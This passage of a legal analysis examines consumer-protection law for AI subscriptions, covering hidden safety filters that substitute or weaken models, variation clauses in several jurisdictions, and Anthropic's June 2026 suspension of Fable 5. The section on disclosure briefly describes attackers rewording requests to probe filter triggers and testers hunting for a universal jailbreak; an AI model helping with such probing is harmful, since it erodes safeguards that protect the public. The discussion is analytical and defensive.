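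The Belong case closely fits a company that replaces Model B with Model A for every request and keeps billing for Model B. It fits less well if a filter diverts only an occasional request, because Model B remains available for everything else. A court might decide that customers don't expect to be told about each rare diversion, though it would be harder to persuade if diversions were frequent.

### Pascual v. Anthropic

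Isabelo Pascual's lawsuit, filed in federal court in California, alleges that Claude subscribers paid full price for less than they had bought. *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (Drecksler, 2026) describes two grievances in the complaint. The first is that, from 26 March 2026, customers used up their five-hour limits faster during busy weekday hours. The second is that technical faults in March and April, which Anthropic acknowledged, weakened Claude Code's reasoning, made it repeat work and used up allowances sooner than expected.

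Anthropic reset customers' limits, and on 6 May it raised them and dropped the peak-hours rule. Pascual alleges that Anthropic refunded nobody for the earlier period. The suit, still a proposed class action in August 2026, covers Pro and Max subscribers who bought directly from Anthropic between 4 March and 6 May.

A fault that weakens a model's reasoning feels to customers much like a deliberate performance cut, but the legal difference is what the company knew. Anthropic could not have warned customers about a fault before discovering it, but a company that installs a hidden filter knows about it from the start. If Pascual wins money for an accidental decline, subscribers who suffered a deliberate, secret one should have a stronger claim.

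A loss in Pascual would reveal less about hidden filters, because a court might treat occasional faults as a normal part of any software service. The judge in Kahn v. Anthropic has already rejected a claim about limits that changed in the middle of a billing period. A proposed class action against the AI search company Perplexity may be a closer comparison for changes made without telling the customer. According to Law360's *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*, two users allege that the company sold fixed-term subscriptions and then sharply reduced the service partway through without notice.

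### Whether disclosure helps people misuse the model

Anthropic gave a serious reason for hiding one of Fable 5's safeguards. If attackers see a notice whenever the filter catches a request, they can reword the request until no notice appears. When the safeguard lowers the quality of the answer without notice, they don't know whether the new wording worked and may waste weeks on a poor answer.

Hiding a safeguard can also benefit honest customers. In a statement that frb reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, with very few false positives. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", it wrote, warning that making the safeguard visible would mean more false positives while Anthropic improved the filter. On that account, some harmless users would lose access to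 Fable 5 for certain requests because the safeguard was made visible.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that a company could tell customers that it switches models, and notify them when it does, without revealing what triggers a switch. Disclosing the practice gives attackers little help, since any competent attacker already assumes that a frontier model has filters. Notifying customers of each switch helps attackers more, because someone who submits the same request in 50 wordings and sees a notice on 46 of them has found four that work and learned something about the trigger.

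Several facts still support the reply. Attackers can often spot a substitution without a notice, just as the Codex user noticed one from the tool's speed and style. A company can also make probing expensive, which Anthropic says is why it bills for some refusals, or suspend accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter.

The best evidence that safeguards can work without secrecy comes from Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards, which were visible from the start. The company reported that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses the safeguards entirely, and found none, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Since Anthropic could show customers a notice for hacking requests, it is hard to see why it needed secrecy for requests about training language models, except to launch sooner.

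Misleading-conduct law does not require a company to disclose what triggered a model switch or performance cut, because the customer's false belief is about which model answered or how well it performed. A company that cannot notify customers immediately could send a monthly summary, such as "Model A answered 38 of your 412 requests." Subscribers could then judge whether the plan was worth its price, while an attacker would learn little about whether a particular wording triggers a switch. The summary would come too late for customers who had already relied on a weakened answer, so it suits model substitutions better than performance cuts.

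### A filter that affects two customers differently

Suppose an ordinary user and a security researcher both pay $50 a month for a plan with Model B, and that:

- an otherwise identical plan with only Model A costs $20
- each customer makes 500 equally valuable requests a month
- the filter flags 2% of the ordinary user's requests and 60% of the researcher's
- one subscriber in 100 is a security researcher and the rest are ordinary users.

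Model B adds $30 to the price. If Model A answers the flagged requests, each customer loses a share of that $30. If the company refuses the requests, each loses a share of the full $50.

| | Ordinary user | Security researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged requests per month | 10 | 300 |
| Monthly loss if Model A answers | $0.60 | $18 |
| Monthly loss if the company refuses | $1 | $30 |

Across all subscribers, the filter flags 2.58% of requests. The company could truthfully advertise that the filter affects "under 3% of requests on average", although the researcher's rate is more than 20 times the average.

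If the company announced the switch, the researcher would see about ten notices on the first day and could move to the $20 plan the next month, losing $18 in total. An open refusal would be just as obvious but would cost the researcher more in that first month. If the company substituted the model without saying so, the researcher might keep renewing and lose $216 over a year. A hidden performance cut could cost far more than the subscription if a poor answer led the researcher to approve unsafe software.

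The ordinary user has little to complain about under any of the four designs. Even if the company hid the switch, it could argue that ten requests out of 500 would not have changed anyone's decision to buy. The researcher could show that the filter mattered, but might struggle to show that it misled enough people, because one subscriber in 100 is unlikely to be a "significant minority" under the FTC's test. If the company had advertised the plan to security researchers, however, the 60% figure would seriously damage its defense.

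Many consumer protections also don't cover researchers who use the plan for work, so the people who lose the most from a security filter often have the weakest rights.

With a notice at each switch, the researcher would learn about the problem only after paying. Anthropic's help page warns users to expect "high fallback rates" even for routine cybersecurity tasks. The researcher needed that information before subscribing, so it would be more useful beside the subscribe button than in a help article.

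## Contract terms that let a provider change or withdraw models

A subscriber may lose access to a model, or find out after paying that a filter blocks half of their work. Their contract almost certainly contains a variation clause, which lets the provider change the service. The same clause may be enforceable in California but not in Germany.

### What the current terms allow

AI companies name their models on sales pages but mostly not in their terms. Google, for example, lists Gemini 4 Carbon as part of a paid plan. The additional terms for its paid AI plans (Google, 2026) cover prices, cancellation and refunds but have no clause on removing a model, so a customer has to look for one in the general terms.

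Anthropic gives itself the most freedom. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for most of the world reserve the right to modify, suspend or discontinue the services "in whole or in part, at any time without notice to you". Anthropic says it will "strive" to give notice if it stops offering a service, and it accepts no liability for any change. Its separate *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) promise 30 days' notice of significant cuts "where feasible", with exceptions for urgent situations such as preventing abuse. Anthropic makes the same promise to British customers.

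OpenAI lists "Security or safety reasons" among its examples of why it may change its services. In its *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of harmful changes "to these Terms". Its *Europe Terms of Use* omit those three words, so the promise also covers harmful changes to the service. An American subscriber who loses a model has no such promise to rely on. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November 2026, prevail if the documents conflict.

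xAI, the maker of Grok, now contracts with customers as SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) let it change or end the service for any reason, "or no reason where permitted by applicable law". For Europeans it must have "a reasonable and valid basis", but its examples include changes in its own policy or finances. SpaceXSI also warns that it may never make preview features generally available. That warning would help it if subscribers complained about a staged release that stopped at the first stage.

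In the United States, Google (2026) promises reasonable notice of changes that significantly harm customers, except in urgent situations. Google (2026) goes further in its Belgian terms by promising to change or stop services only "for valid reasons", which include safety.

| Terms | Notice of a harmful change to the service | Exit or refund |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, most countries | Promised only if it discontinues services | Refund of prepaid, unused services if it discontinues them |
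| OpenAI, Europe | 30 days | No refund promised after a change |
| Anthropic, most countries | None promised | Part refund only if Anthropic itself ends the subscription without a breach by the customer |
| Anthropic, Europe | 30 days where feasible | Part refund if the customer leaves after a significant change |
| Google, United States | Reasonable notice, except in urgent situations | No refund right specific to changes |
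| Google, Belgium | Reasonable notice by email, except in urgent situations | Right to end the contract if the harm is more than minor |
| SpaceXSI, most countries | Promised only if it discontinues the service | "Any applicable refund" if it discontinues the service |
| SpaceXSI, Europe | No fixed period | Same as elsewhere |

Refund promises that depend on a service ending may not help customers who lose access to a single model. OpenAI defines its services as ChatGPT, its other products and the associated apps and websites. If it removed one model and kept ChatGPT running, it could argue that it had not discontinued a service.

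### American contract law

American law limits how much discretion a contract can give one party. A promise to paint a house "if I feel like it" commits the painter to nothing, and courts call such a promise illusory. In a 2012 case against the shoe retailer Zappos, a federal court in Nevada refused to enforce an arbitration clause because Zappos had kept the right to change its terms whenever it liked.

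An AI subscriber would rarely benefit from this rule. A company that removes Model B still supplies Model A, so its promise has some content. Google's prepaid AI credits come closer to an empty promise, because customers can spend them only on features that Google "may" make available "from time to time". The credits still have some value as long as Google offers some features. Even where the rule applies, customers can only get out of the contract and perhaps recover their money. The rule cannot turn a vague promise into a duty to supply Model B.

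Courts often use the implied covenant of good faith to avoid calling a contract illusory. The California case Third Story Music v. Waits (1995) shows a limit to this approach. Warner had bought the right to market recordings by the singer Tom Waits or to refrain from marketing them. The seller complained that Warner had turned down a licensing deal merely to please Waits. The court sided with Warner. Because Warner had paid for its rights, the contract was not illusory, and the court had no need to restrict a freedom the contract expressly granted.

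The director Sondra Locke did better in Locke v. Warner Bros. (1997), where the court let her case go to trial. The studio had agreed to pay her for first refusal on her film projects and was free to reject them, but she produced evidence that it had decided in advance never to work with her. The court held that a studio with the right to reject projects must still consider them honestly.

Under these cases, a company with a broad variation clause can probably remove Model B after an honest review, even if the review was mistaken. The company would be more likely to lose if internal messages showed that the review was a pretext for moving $20 subscribers to a $200 plan. Whether a company breached the duty therefore depends more on its motive than on the outcome, and a subscriber will seldom know the motive before suing. The failed claim in Kahn about mid-period changes probably relied on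 this duty.

### When the sales page becomes part of the contract

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all include an entire-agreement clause in their general terms, under which the written terms are the whole contract, so that a customer can't treat promises in an advertisement as part of it. SpaceXSI also expressly excludes statements by its employees, which would cover an executive's post about an upcoming model.

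The clause gives the provider less protection than it appears to. Anthropic's terms provide that the "content, features, and other services" in a subscription "will be described in the order process", so a customer can argue that the contract itself refers to the order page, including any list of models there. OpenAI's general terms have no equally clear sentence, but they don't explain what a Plus subscriber gets, so a judge has to look at the plan page to find out what the customer bought. The contract claim in Kahn survived, which is consistent with this argument.

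An entire-agreement clause also gives a provider little protection against claims that it misled customers. In Riverisland v. Fresno-Madera (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed borrowers to prove that a lender had lied about the terms of an agreement, even though the document they signed contradicted the lie. The CLRA separately voids any waiver of its protections.

The variation clause limits what a subscriber gains by having the sales page treated as part of the contract. Read together, "includes Model B" and "we may change features from time to time" mean that the plan includes Model B until the company removes it. The subscriber therefore has a good claim if Model B was missing on the first day, but a poor one if the company removed it in the fourth month. A promise of "Model B for 12 months" would strengthen the later claim, because courts usually give a specific promise priority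 over a general power to change the service.

A company whose contract lacks a variation clause cannot fix this by adding one later without telling customers. In Douglas v. U.S. District Court (2007), a telephone company posted new terms on its website without telling an existing customer. The federal appeals court held that the new terms did not bind him, because customers don't have to keep checking a website to see whether their contract has changed.

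### The EU's rules on unfair terms

European courts ask whether the clause was fair. Article 3 of the 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive covers terms that the consumer had no chance to negotiate. Such a term is unfair if, "contrary to the requirement of good faith", it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment.

The Court of Justice explained both parts of that test in Aziz (2013), a case about a Spanish mortgage. To find an imbalance, a court compares the customer's position under the term with their position under ordinary national law. To test good faith, it asks whether a company dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the customer would have agreed to the term in an individual negotiation. A subscriber might well agree that the provider may suspend a model if it finds a serious security flaw, but few would knowingly agree that it may withdraw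 a model they are paying for because it would rather sell that model separately.

An annex to the directive lists terms that may be unfair. Two of them fit variation clauses:

- Item (j) covers terms that let a company alter the contract without a valid reason specified in it.
- Item (k) covers terms that let a company alter "any characteristics" of the product or service without a valid reason.

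Item (k) doesn't require the contract to state the reason, so a company could in principle rely on a good reason that isn't in the contract. The list is only a guide, and a court must still apply the general test.

Item (j) has an exception for contracts of indeterminate duration, which lets a company reserve the right to change the conditions if it must give reasonable notice and the customer is free to leave. A rolling monthly plan probably qualifies, and Google describes its paid plans as running for "an indefinite term". In RWE Vertrieb (2013), a case about gas prices, the Court of Justice held that customers must have a real chance to exercise a right to leave. Someone who has prepaid for a year and cannot get a refund may have that right but has no real chance to use it. Item (k) has no exception for contracts of indeterminate duration.

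A company might argue that the test doesn't apply because the clause defines what it sells. Courts can't review a clearly worded term on the main subject of the contract, and an AI plan could be described as access to a changing selection of models. The argument has some appeal, since customers don't expect a streaming service to keep every film, but it is weaker if the company advertises one model by name. In Matei (2015), the Court of Justice indicated that a lender's power to alter its interest rate was unlikely to be part of the main subject, even though the interest was the price of the loan. A power to remove Model B is similarly separate from the promise to supply it.

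An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, though the rest of the contract still applies. Since Banco Español de Crédito (2012), national courts may not rewrite an unfair term to make it acceptable. A company that reserves too broad a power to change or withdraw models can therefore end up with less power than a narrower term would have given it.

### Conformity under the Digital Content Directive

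Article 7 of the Digital Content Directive requires the service, before any changes, to match the contract, including its description, quality and functionality. If the plan page lists Model B, a plan without that model does not match its description.

Article 8 adds requirements that apply even if the contract is silent. The service must be fit for the normal purposes of services of its type. It must have the features and performance that are normal for that type and that the customer can reasonably expect, given the company's public statements. It must also match any trial version offered before the sale. A company that gives people a free week with Model B and then sells them a plan without it should tell them clearly before they pay that the plan excludes Model B.

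For a continuous service, these duties last as long as the contract does. In a dispute, the company has to prove that the service conformed.

Under article 8, the customer must get the "most recent version available" when the contract is made, unless the parties agree otherwise. A subscriber might argue that this includes a stronger model that the company has finished but gives only to hospitals and banks. The company can answer that the model was not available to consumers, and that a different model is not a newer version of the same service. The company has the stronger argument, and a plan page that names the included models would settle the matter by agreement.

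The company can avoid liability for a feature that falls short of what is normal if it specifically tells the customer about the shortfall and the customer expressly and separately accepts it. A sentence in the general terms is not enough. For a security filter, the company might require the customer to tick a box beside the order button reading "I understand that Model B often refuses security research". The company needs this acceptance only if the filter is unusual for such services. If every rival blocks the same requests, it can argue that blocking them is normal.

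If the service does not conform, the customer can first ask the company to fix it, unless that is impossible or would cost too much. After that, the customer can get a price reduction or, if the problem is more than minor, end the contract.

### When article 19 allows a change

Removing a model from a plan would often break these duties, so the company needs permission. Article 19 grants it on four conditions:

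1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
2. The change costs the customer nothing extra.
3. The company informs the customer of the change clearly and comprehensibly.
4. If the change harms the customer's access or use by more than a minor amount, the company also gives reasonable advance notice in a lasting form, such as an email. The notice must describe the change, its date and the customer's right to leave.

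A customer who suffers more than minor harm then has at least 30 days to end the contract free of charge and get back the fee for the unused period. The 30 days run from the notice or the change, whichever is later. The company can avoid giving this right only by letting the customer keep the unchanged service at no extra cost, for example by leaving Model B available to existing annual subscribers until they renew.

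The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention new technical conditions, a growing number of users and "other important operational reasons" as grounds for a change. The clause must state a reason that a customer can recognise and a court can check. Whether safety is a valid reason, and what evidence it requires, is a separate question.

Google's Belgian terms follow article 19 closely. SpaceXSI's are more open to challenge, because "other directional changes" in its business could describe almost anything. OpenAI's list gives recognisable reasons but introduces them with "for example", which leaves room for unlisted ones. OpenAI also tells Europeans who dislike a change that they "must stop using" its services and doesn't mention a refund for the unused period. Their statutory right to leave still applies, as OpenAI acknowledges in general terms, but a notice that omitted it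 would fail the fourth condition.

The urgent exceptions in Anthropic's and Google's terms are harder to reconcile with Article 19, which has no express exception for emergencies. A company that discovers that Model B helps people break into power stations will want to act immediately. It could argue that a few hours' notice is "reasonably in advance" in such a case, or that security law obliges it to act. A customer could reply that the company may act immediately if it must, but should then pay for the missing days of notice.

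The outcome also depends on what counts as minor harm, which courts judge objectively. Suppose a plan has five models and the company retires the oldest after releasing a better successor. Most subscribers lose nothing, so the harm is probably minor, even for someone who was fond of the old model's style. Removing the flagship model that the company used to sell the plan is clearly more serious. Keeping a model but blocking its use for biology falls in between. Courts consider the normal purpose of the service, so a subscriber who uses it for biology might lose the case unless the company had promoted that use.

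### Court rulings on changes to streaming services

No European court appears to have ruled on the removal of an AI model from a paid plan. The closest decisions come from Germany and concern television and film.

In 2007 Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down a clause that let the pay-television company Premiere alter its programme packages. German law allows a company to reserve the right to change what it supplies only if customers can reasonably be expected to accept the changes, and Premiere's clause was not limited to such changes. A list of models in an AI plan is much like a list of channels, so this ruling may be the most useful one for a subscriber.

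On 3 January 2024, Amazon emailed members of Prime, its delivery and entertainment subscription, to announce that Prime Video would show advertisements from 5 February. Members could avoid them by paying an extra €2.99 a month. Amazon didn't ask for consent. A consumer organisation sued, arguing that the email misled customers by suggesting that Amazon could change the contract on its own.

On 16 December 2025, the Munich regional court ordered Amazon to stop, and each further breach could cost it up to €250,000 (LG München I, 2025). *Introduction of advertising on Amazon Prime inadmissible without customer consent* (Schmitz-Berndt, 2026) reports that the court considered the change unlawful without the customers' agreement. On that view, an email announcing a model's removal can itself break the law if the contract does not permit the removal. Amazon's offer to keep the old service for a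 surcharge would not have satisfied article 19 either, because the customer must be able to keep it at no extra cost.

A more senior court reached a different result seven months later. A consumer organisation had brought a collective action seeking compensation for people who joined before the advertisements began. On 17 July 2026 BayObLG (2026), Bavaria's highest regional court, dismissed the action and ordered the organisation to pay the costs. It also held that Amazon's implied claim that it was entitled to make the change was not the kind of statement that the German ban on misleading conduct covers.

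The two courts disagree about whether such an email is misleading, and the Federal Court of Justice may have to decide. The published judgment is indexed under contract interpretation and agreements on quality, which suggests that customers had trouble showing that Amazon had promised a service without advertisements. AI subscribers should find it easier to prove that they were promised a particular model if their plan page named it. It is less certain that thousands of them could recover money in one action, because they may have seen different versions of the page.

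Companies have fared badly in Germany when they relied on clauses about price. Raising the price of an unchanged plan is the mirror image of removing a model and charging the same, so these cases are useful by analogy:

- In November 2023 the Berlin Court of Appeal held that Netflix needed a legitimate interest to change prices on its own, and found none. IRIS, a newsletter on European media law, reports that none of Netflix's price clauses has survived review by the German courts.
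- Landgericht Köln (2025), the Cologne regional court, found several increases in one Netflix customer's fee invalid, beginning with a rise from €11.99 to €13.99 in December 2017. The customer had clicked a button agreeing to the increases, but the court did not treat the click as real consent because Netflix had presented the change as one it was entitled to make.
- In 2025 the Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court declared Amazon's clause on Prime fees void, according to MTR Legal's *Price adjustment clause for Amazon Prime membership fees not valid*. The clause had tied increases to reasonable discretion and "objective criteria".

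Under the Düsseldorf ruling, an AI company probably could not make a vague clause valid just by adding the word "reasonable". The Cologne ruling suggests that clicking OK on a pop-up reading "Your plan is changing" would not count as agreeing to lose a model.

The analogy between raising a price and withdrawing a model has limits. A court can measure a price rise exactly, and a company can usually wait a month before charging more. The company may have better reasons to act quickly when it removes a model than when it raises a price.

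In the United States, however, a federal judge in Washington State dismissed Napoleon v. Amazon, a proposed class action over the same advertisements. The judge treated the advertisements as a change to membership benefits, which Amazon's terms allowed, rather than as a price increase.

### The United Kingdom

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 keeps the EU's fairness test in section 62 and a similar list of terms that may be unfair in Schedule 2. The list includes terms that let a company alter the contract without a valid reason stated in it, alter the characteristics of a service or digital content without a valid reason, or decide the characteristics of what it is selling after the customer is bound. A term offering "access to models of our choice" comes close to the last of these.

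Britain did not adopt article 19, but section 40 of the Act may be stricter. If a contract lets the company modify digital content, the modified content must still be of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. A valid variation clause therefore allows the company to improve Model B or add Model C, but not to remove Model B from a plan described as including it unless the customer expressly agrees.

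Section 40 covers digital content, which the Act defines as data "produced and supplied in digital form". A chatbot's answers fit that definition, but a court might decide that a subscription is a service. Section 50 would then apply, and anything the company tells customers about the service would become a term of the contract if they take it into account when deciding to buy. An entire-agreement clause, like the one in Anthropic's British terms, cannot prevent this.

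But under section 50, a statement is subject to any qualification the company gave on the same occasion. Anthropic's pricing-page warning about changes at its discretion could count as one, though a court would still ask whether that discretion was fair. The customer's usual remedy under either section is a price reduction. The Act gives customers no special right to end the contract after a harmful change, so an annual subscriber in London may find it harder to cancel than one in Dublin.

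### Australia

Section 23 of the Australian Consumer Law (ACL) makes an unfair term in a standard consumer or small-business contract void. Under section 24, a term is unfair if it causes a significant imbalance between the parties, is not "reasonably necessary" to protect the company's legitimate interests, and would cause detriment if the company relied on it. The company must prove that the term is reasonably necessary. Section 25 gives examples of terms that may be unfair, including one that lets only one side vary what it supplies.

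Australia's legitimate-interest defence suits a company that withholds models for safety better than anything in American or EU law, because it is part of the test for unfairness. But the company has to justify the whole clause, so if the clause allows removal for any reason, evidence that one model is dangerous justifies only a small part of it. In 2017 the Federal Court struck out eight terms in the waste company JJ Richards' small-business contracts, including one that let it raise prices unilaterally. Since November 2023 a company can be fined for using an unfair term. Before then, it would only have lost the term.

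Australia's consumer guarantees help subscribers less than Europe's conformity rules do. Services must be provided with due care and skill, and must be reasonably fit for any purpose the customer made known, but only goods have to match their description. Software counts as goods, so a downloaded program must match its description, but a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers is probably a service. A subscriber who loses Model B would therefore rely mainly on the contract and the ban on misleading conduct.

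A foreign company can't avoid the Australian consumer guarantees by choosing foreign law. Valve, the American owner of the games shop Steam, argued that the law of Washington State governed its contracts. The Federal Court applied the guarantees anyway in 2016 and found that Valve had misled customers by telling them they had no right to refunds. It later fined the company A$3 million. In its general terms, Anthropic tells customers that they waive "any claims that may arise under the laws of other jurisdictions". An Australian court would give that waiver little weight, and the ACCC might regard it as misleading.

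### One clause in four legal systems

Suppose a company's terms contain the sentence "We may change or remove any model at any time." Its plan page lists Models A and B for $20 a month or $240 a year. A plan with only Model A would be worth $12 a month. The company removes Model B and gives no reason. One customer is exactly three months into an annual plan, and another is nine days into a 30-day billing month.

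| System | Does the clause protect the company? | Annual customer's likely recovery | Monthly customer's likely recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually | Nothing | Nothing |
| European Union | No | $72, or $180 if the customer leaves | $5.60, or $14 if the customer leaves |
| United Kingdom | Probably not | $72 | $5.60 |
| Australia | Probably not | $72 | $5.60 |

The $72 is Model B's $8 monthly value over the remaining nine months, and the $180 is the whole fee for those months. The monthly figures are one month's value and fee, prorated for 21 of 30 days.

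In the United States, the clause is enforceable because it is clear and the customer still gets Model A. It does not protect the company if the page promised Model B for the full year, or if the company used its power under the clause dishonestly. It also does not defeat a claim that the company already planned to remove Model B when it took the customer's money, because that claim concerns what the customer was told.

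In the EU, the clause fails the first requirement of article 19 because it gives no reason. It is probably also unfair under the 1993 directive. A court can't repair it by adding the words "for safety reasons", even if the company did have a safety reason. The company then has no valid variation clause, and has supplied a plan that doesn't conform.

In Britain the company could point out that the monthly customer was free to leave. That helps with a rolling contract only if the company also had to give reasonable notice, and the words "at any time" suggest that it did not. In Australia the company would have to prove that it needed such a broad power, and explain why a clause limited to security, legal orders and the replacement of old models would not have been enough.

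The amounts are small for each customer, and many monthly subscribers would cancel. For an annual customer in the EU, the right to end the contract is worth two and a half times the price reduction.

Of the real terms, Anthropic's general version is closest to the hypothetical clause. American customers have the least protection against it, but Anthropic's legal risk is greater in Australia. This is because Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI give Europeans softer terms but apply their general terms to Australians, even though Australian law on unfair terms is much closer to Europe's than to California's.

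## The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The company in that example gave no reason for removing Model B. Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 because the US government had ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using them. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and some customers had just paid $200 for a month of the plan that allowed the most use of it.

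### What Anthropic promised and when access ended

At the launch on Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic said most paid plans would include Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, after which subscribers would need usage credits. The company was unsure it had enough computing capacity, but it hoped to restore Fable 5 to the plans later and said it would "communicate any changes ahead of time". A month's subscription to one of these plans bought that day therefore included Fable 5 for only 14 days.

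Anthropic received the export control directive on Friday at 5:21pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it. Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it considered the flaw too minor to justify a recall. It complied with the directive and apologised to customers.

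CADE pointed out in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it cut off Americans too because the order took effect immediately and it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute to find out when it would stop answering. The model stopped at 9:59pm Eastern time, more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived, and the script received an error message recommending Opus 4.8. All other Claude models kept working. In *Fable 5 Access Suspended*, a customer called geekorthodox said they had joined Pro the day before, mainly to try Fable 5, and were already disappointed that the plan would include it only until 22 June.

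### The return in July

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic had added a stricter filter to block the reported bypass, and admitted that the filter would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. It had also changed the allowance so that subscribers could use up to half their weekly usage limit on Fable 5 until 7 July, and would then need credits.

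Anthropic postponed that deadline to 12 July and then to 19 July, Free Press Journal reported. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) noted that this time the company had chosen to remove the model, and that the first extension followed an online backlash.

Since 20 July, Max plans and premium Team seats have let subscribers use up to half their weekly limit on Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. The weekly limit fell by a third that day because a temporary bonus ended (The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*), so the amount of Fable 5 they could use also fell by a third. Pro subscribers lost the included access but could get a one-time credit of $100, five times their monthly fee. At launch prices, the credit would buy two million output tokens from Fable 5.

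Willison (2026) attributes Anthropic's change of plan to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, asking why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. There is no sign that fear of consumer law influenced the decision.

Mythos 5 returned more gradually. The government approved access for some US organisations on 26 June, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners when Fable 5 came back.

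### The refund offer

Anthropic appears to have offered refunds, but the terms are known only from press and customer reports. Its statements of 12 and 30 June do not mention the offer. Neither does its help page, *Requesting a refund for a paid Claude plan*, in a copy that a third party saved on 20 June. The page gives only Anthropic's general policy that payments are non-refundable unless its terms or the law provide otherwise.

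Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026), citing Forbes, reported that customers who had upgraded to Pro, Max or Team between 9 and 14 June could get a prorated refund if they cancelled by 20 June, but said it had found no Anthropic page confirming those dates. *Fable 5被禁，Anthropic开始退钱了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gave the same deadline, 11:59pm on 20 June. It added that customers had to cancel in a desktop browser, and that some had received the offer by email while others had to ask support for a refund. The two reports may have the same origin, so their agreement is only moderate evidence that the deadline is correct.

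According to 新智元, many customers who had paid $220, probably the $200 plan plus tax, were offered refunds of about half. One complained that Anthropic would refund only part of the cost of upgrading, keep the price of the original plan and end access to both. Another said they were refused a refund because they had cancelled too quickly. These are individual complaints, and the customers may have had different starting plans or usage.

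Anthropic sent people who had subscribed through Apple's App Store to Apple for refunds. Anthropic's *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan* states the general rule that only Apple can refund those payments, at its own discretion. That arrangement determines who processes the refund, but it does not remove a customer's statutory rights against whichever company legally sold the subscription.

The reported dates make some legal sense, because they cover the customers whom Fable 5 could have persuaded to pay. Someone who subscribed in May did not rely on the launch. But the offer required customers to leave, so it didn't help subscribers who wanted to keep Claude and pay less for the weeks without Fable 5.

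The offer also added little for new subscribers in Europe. EU and British law let consumers withdraw from most online service contracts within 14 days, and Anthropic gives refunds during that period, reduced to account for use, according to its help page. A customer in Dublin who subscribed on 12 June could withdraw until 26 June, regardless of the special offer's deadline.

### How a government order changes the contract

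A company does not have to break the law to keep a contract. American courts excuse a party from performing a contract when an unexpected event makes that impracticable, and they treat a government order as such an event. California's Civil Code also excuses performance prevented "by the operation of law".

Being excused from delivering does not entitle a seller to keep the customer's money, because the customer paid for something that never came. If a city closes a theatre on the night of a play, the theatre is excused from performing but must refund the tickets. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this reasoning in Fibrosa (1942). A Polish company had paid an English manufacturer £1,000 in advance for machinery. Germany then occupied Poland, which made delivery illegal. The manufacturer no longer had to deliver the machinery, but it had to return the £1,000.

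English lawyers call the end of such a contract "frustration." A 1943 Act of Parliament lets the customer recover advance payments even if the company has partly performed, though a court may let the company keep something for its expenses. American law usually reaches a similar result by requiring each side to pay for the benefits it has received.

The doctrine of frustration applies more readily when an event defeats a whole contract than when it disrupts part of one. Claude subscribers could still use every other model, and the order lasted 18 days. An English court would almost certainly hold that the subscription continued, so a customer could not use the 1943 Act to recover the fee and would have to rely on consumer law.

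Many business contracts cover such events with a force majeure clause, which excuses a party for events outside its control and often lists government action among them. The organisations that lost Mythos 5 would have had to check their contracts for such a clause first. Even if a clause excuses the supplier from providing a service, it may not let the supplier keep charging for it. In consumer contracts, the EU's list of terms that may be unfair includes those that make customers meet all their obligations even when the company does not meet its own.

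Anthropic's excuse is complicated by the fact that the order did not forbid it to serve Americans. An American customer could argue that Anthropic could not keep serving Americans because it had no nationality checks, which was a business choice. That argument seems weak here because the order arrived without warning on a Friday afternoon. It would be stronger if a similar order came, since Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* has already advised developers to consider whether they need such checks.

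Anthropic may also have had some warning of the order. 新智元 reported that officials had privately urged the company before the launch not to deploy either model. If so, Anthropic took a known risk when it promised two weeks of access. But the officials reportedly made only a request, and Anthropic says it had worked with the government on testing Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

### What Anthropic owed its subscribers

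In the United States, Anthropic probably owed most subscribers nothing, because its terms let it suspend services without notice. It would do better to rely on that clause than on the government's order, because a company excused from a contract by a government order may still have to refund payments for services it did not supply.

A subscriber could argue that Anthropic's specific promise of access until 22 June took priority over its general power to suspend. If a court agreed, the order would protect Anthropic from damages, but the subscriber could ask for the value of the missing days. Anthropic's standard promotion terms also let it "modify, suspend, or end" an offer at any time. The subscriber's argument would fail if those terms covered the launch offer, but it is not clear that they did.

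EU customers who bought between 9 and 12 June had a much better claim. Anthropic had publicly described their plan as including Fable 5 until 22 June, so without the model the plan did not conform. A price reduction under the Digital Content Directive does not depend on fault, so the order is no defence. Because the order meant Anthropic could not lawfully restore Fable 5, customers could skip the request for a fix and claim a price reduction or, if the problem was more than minor, end the contract.

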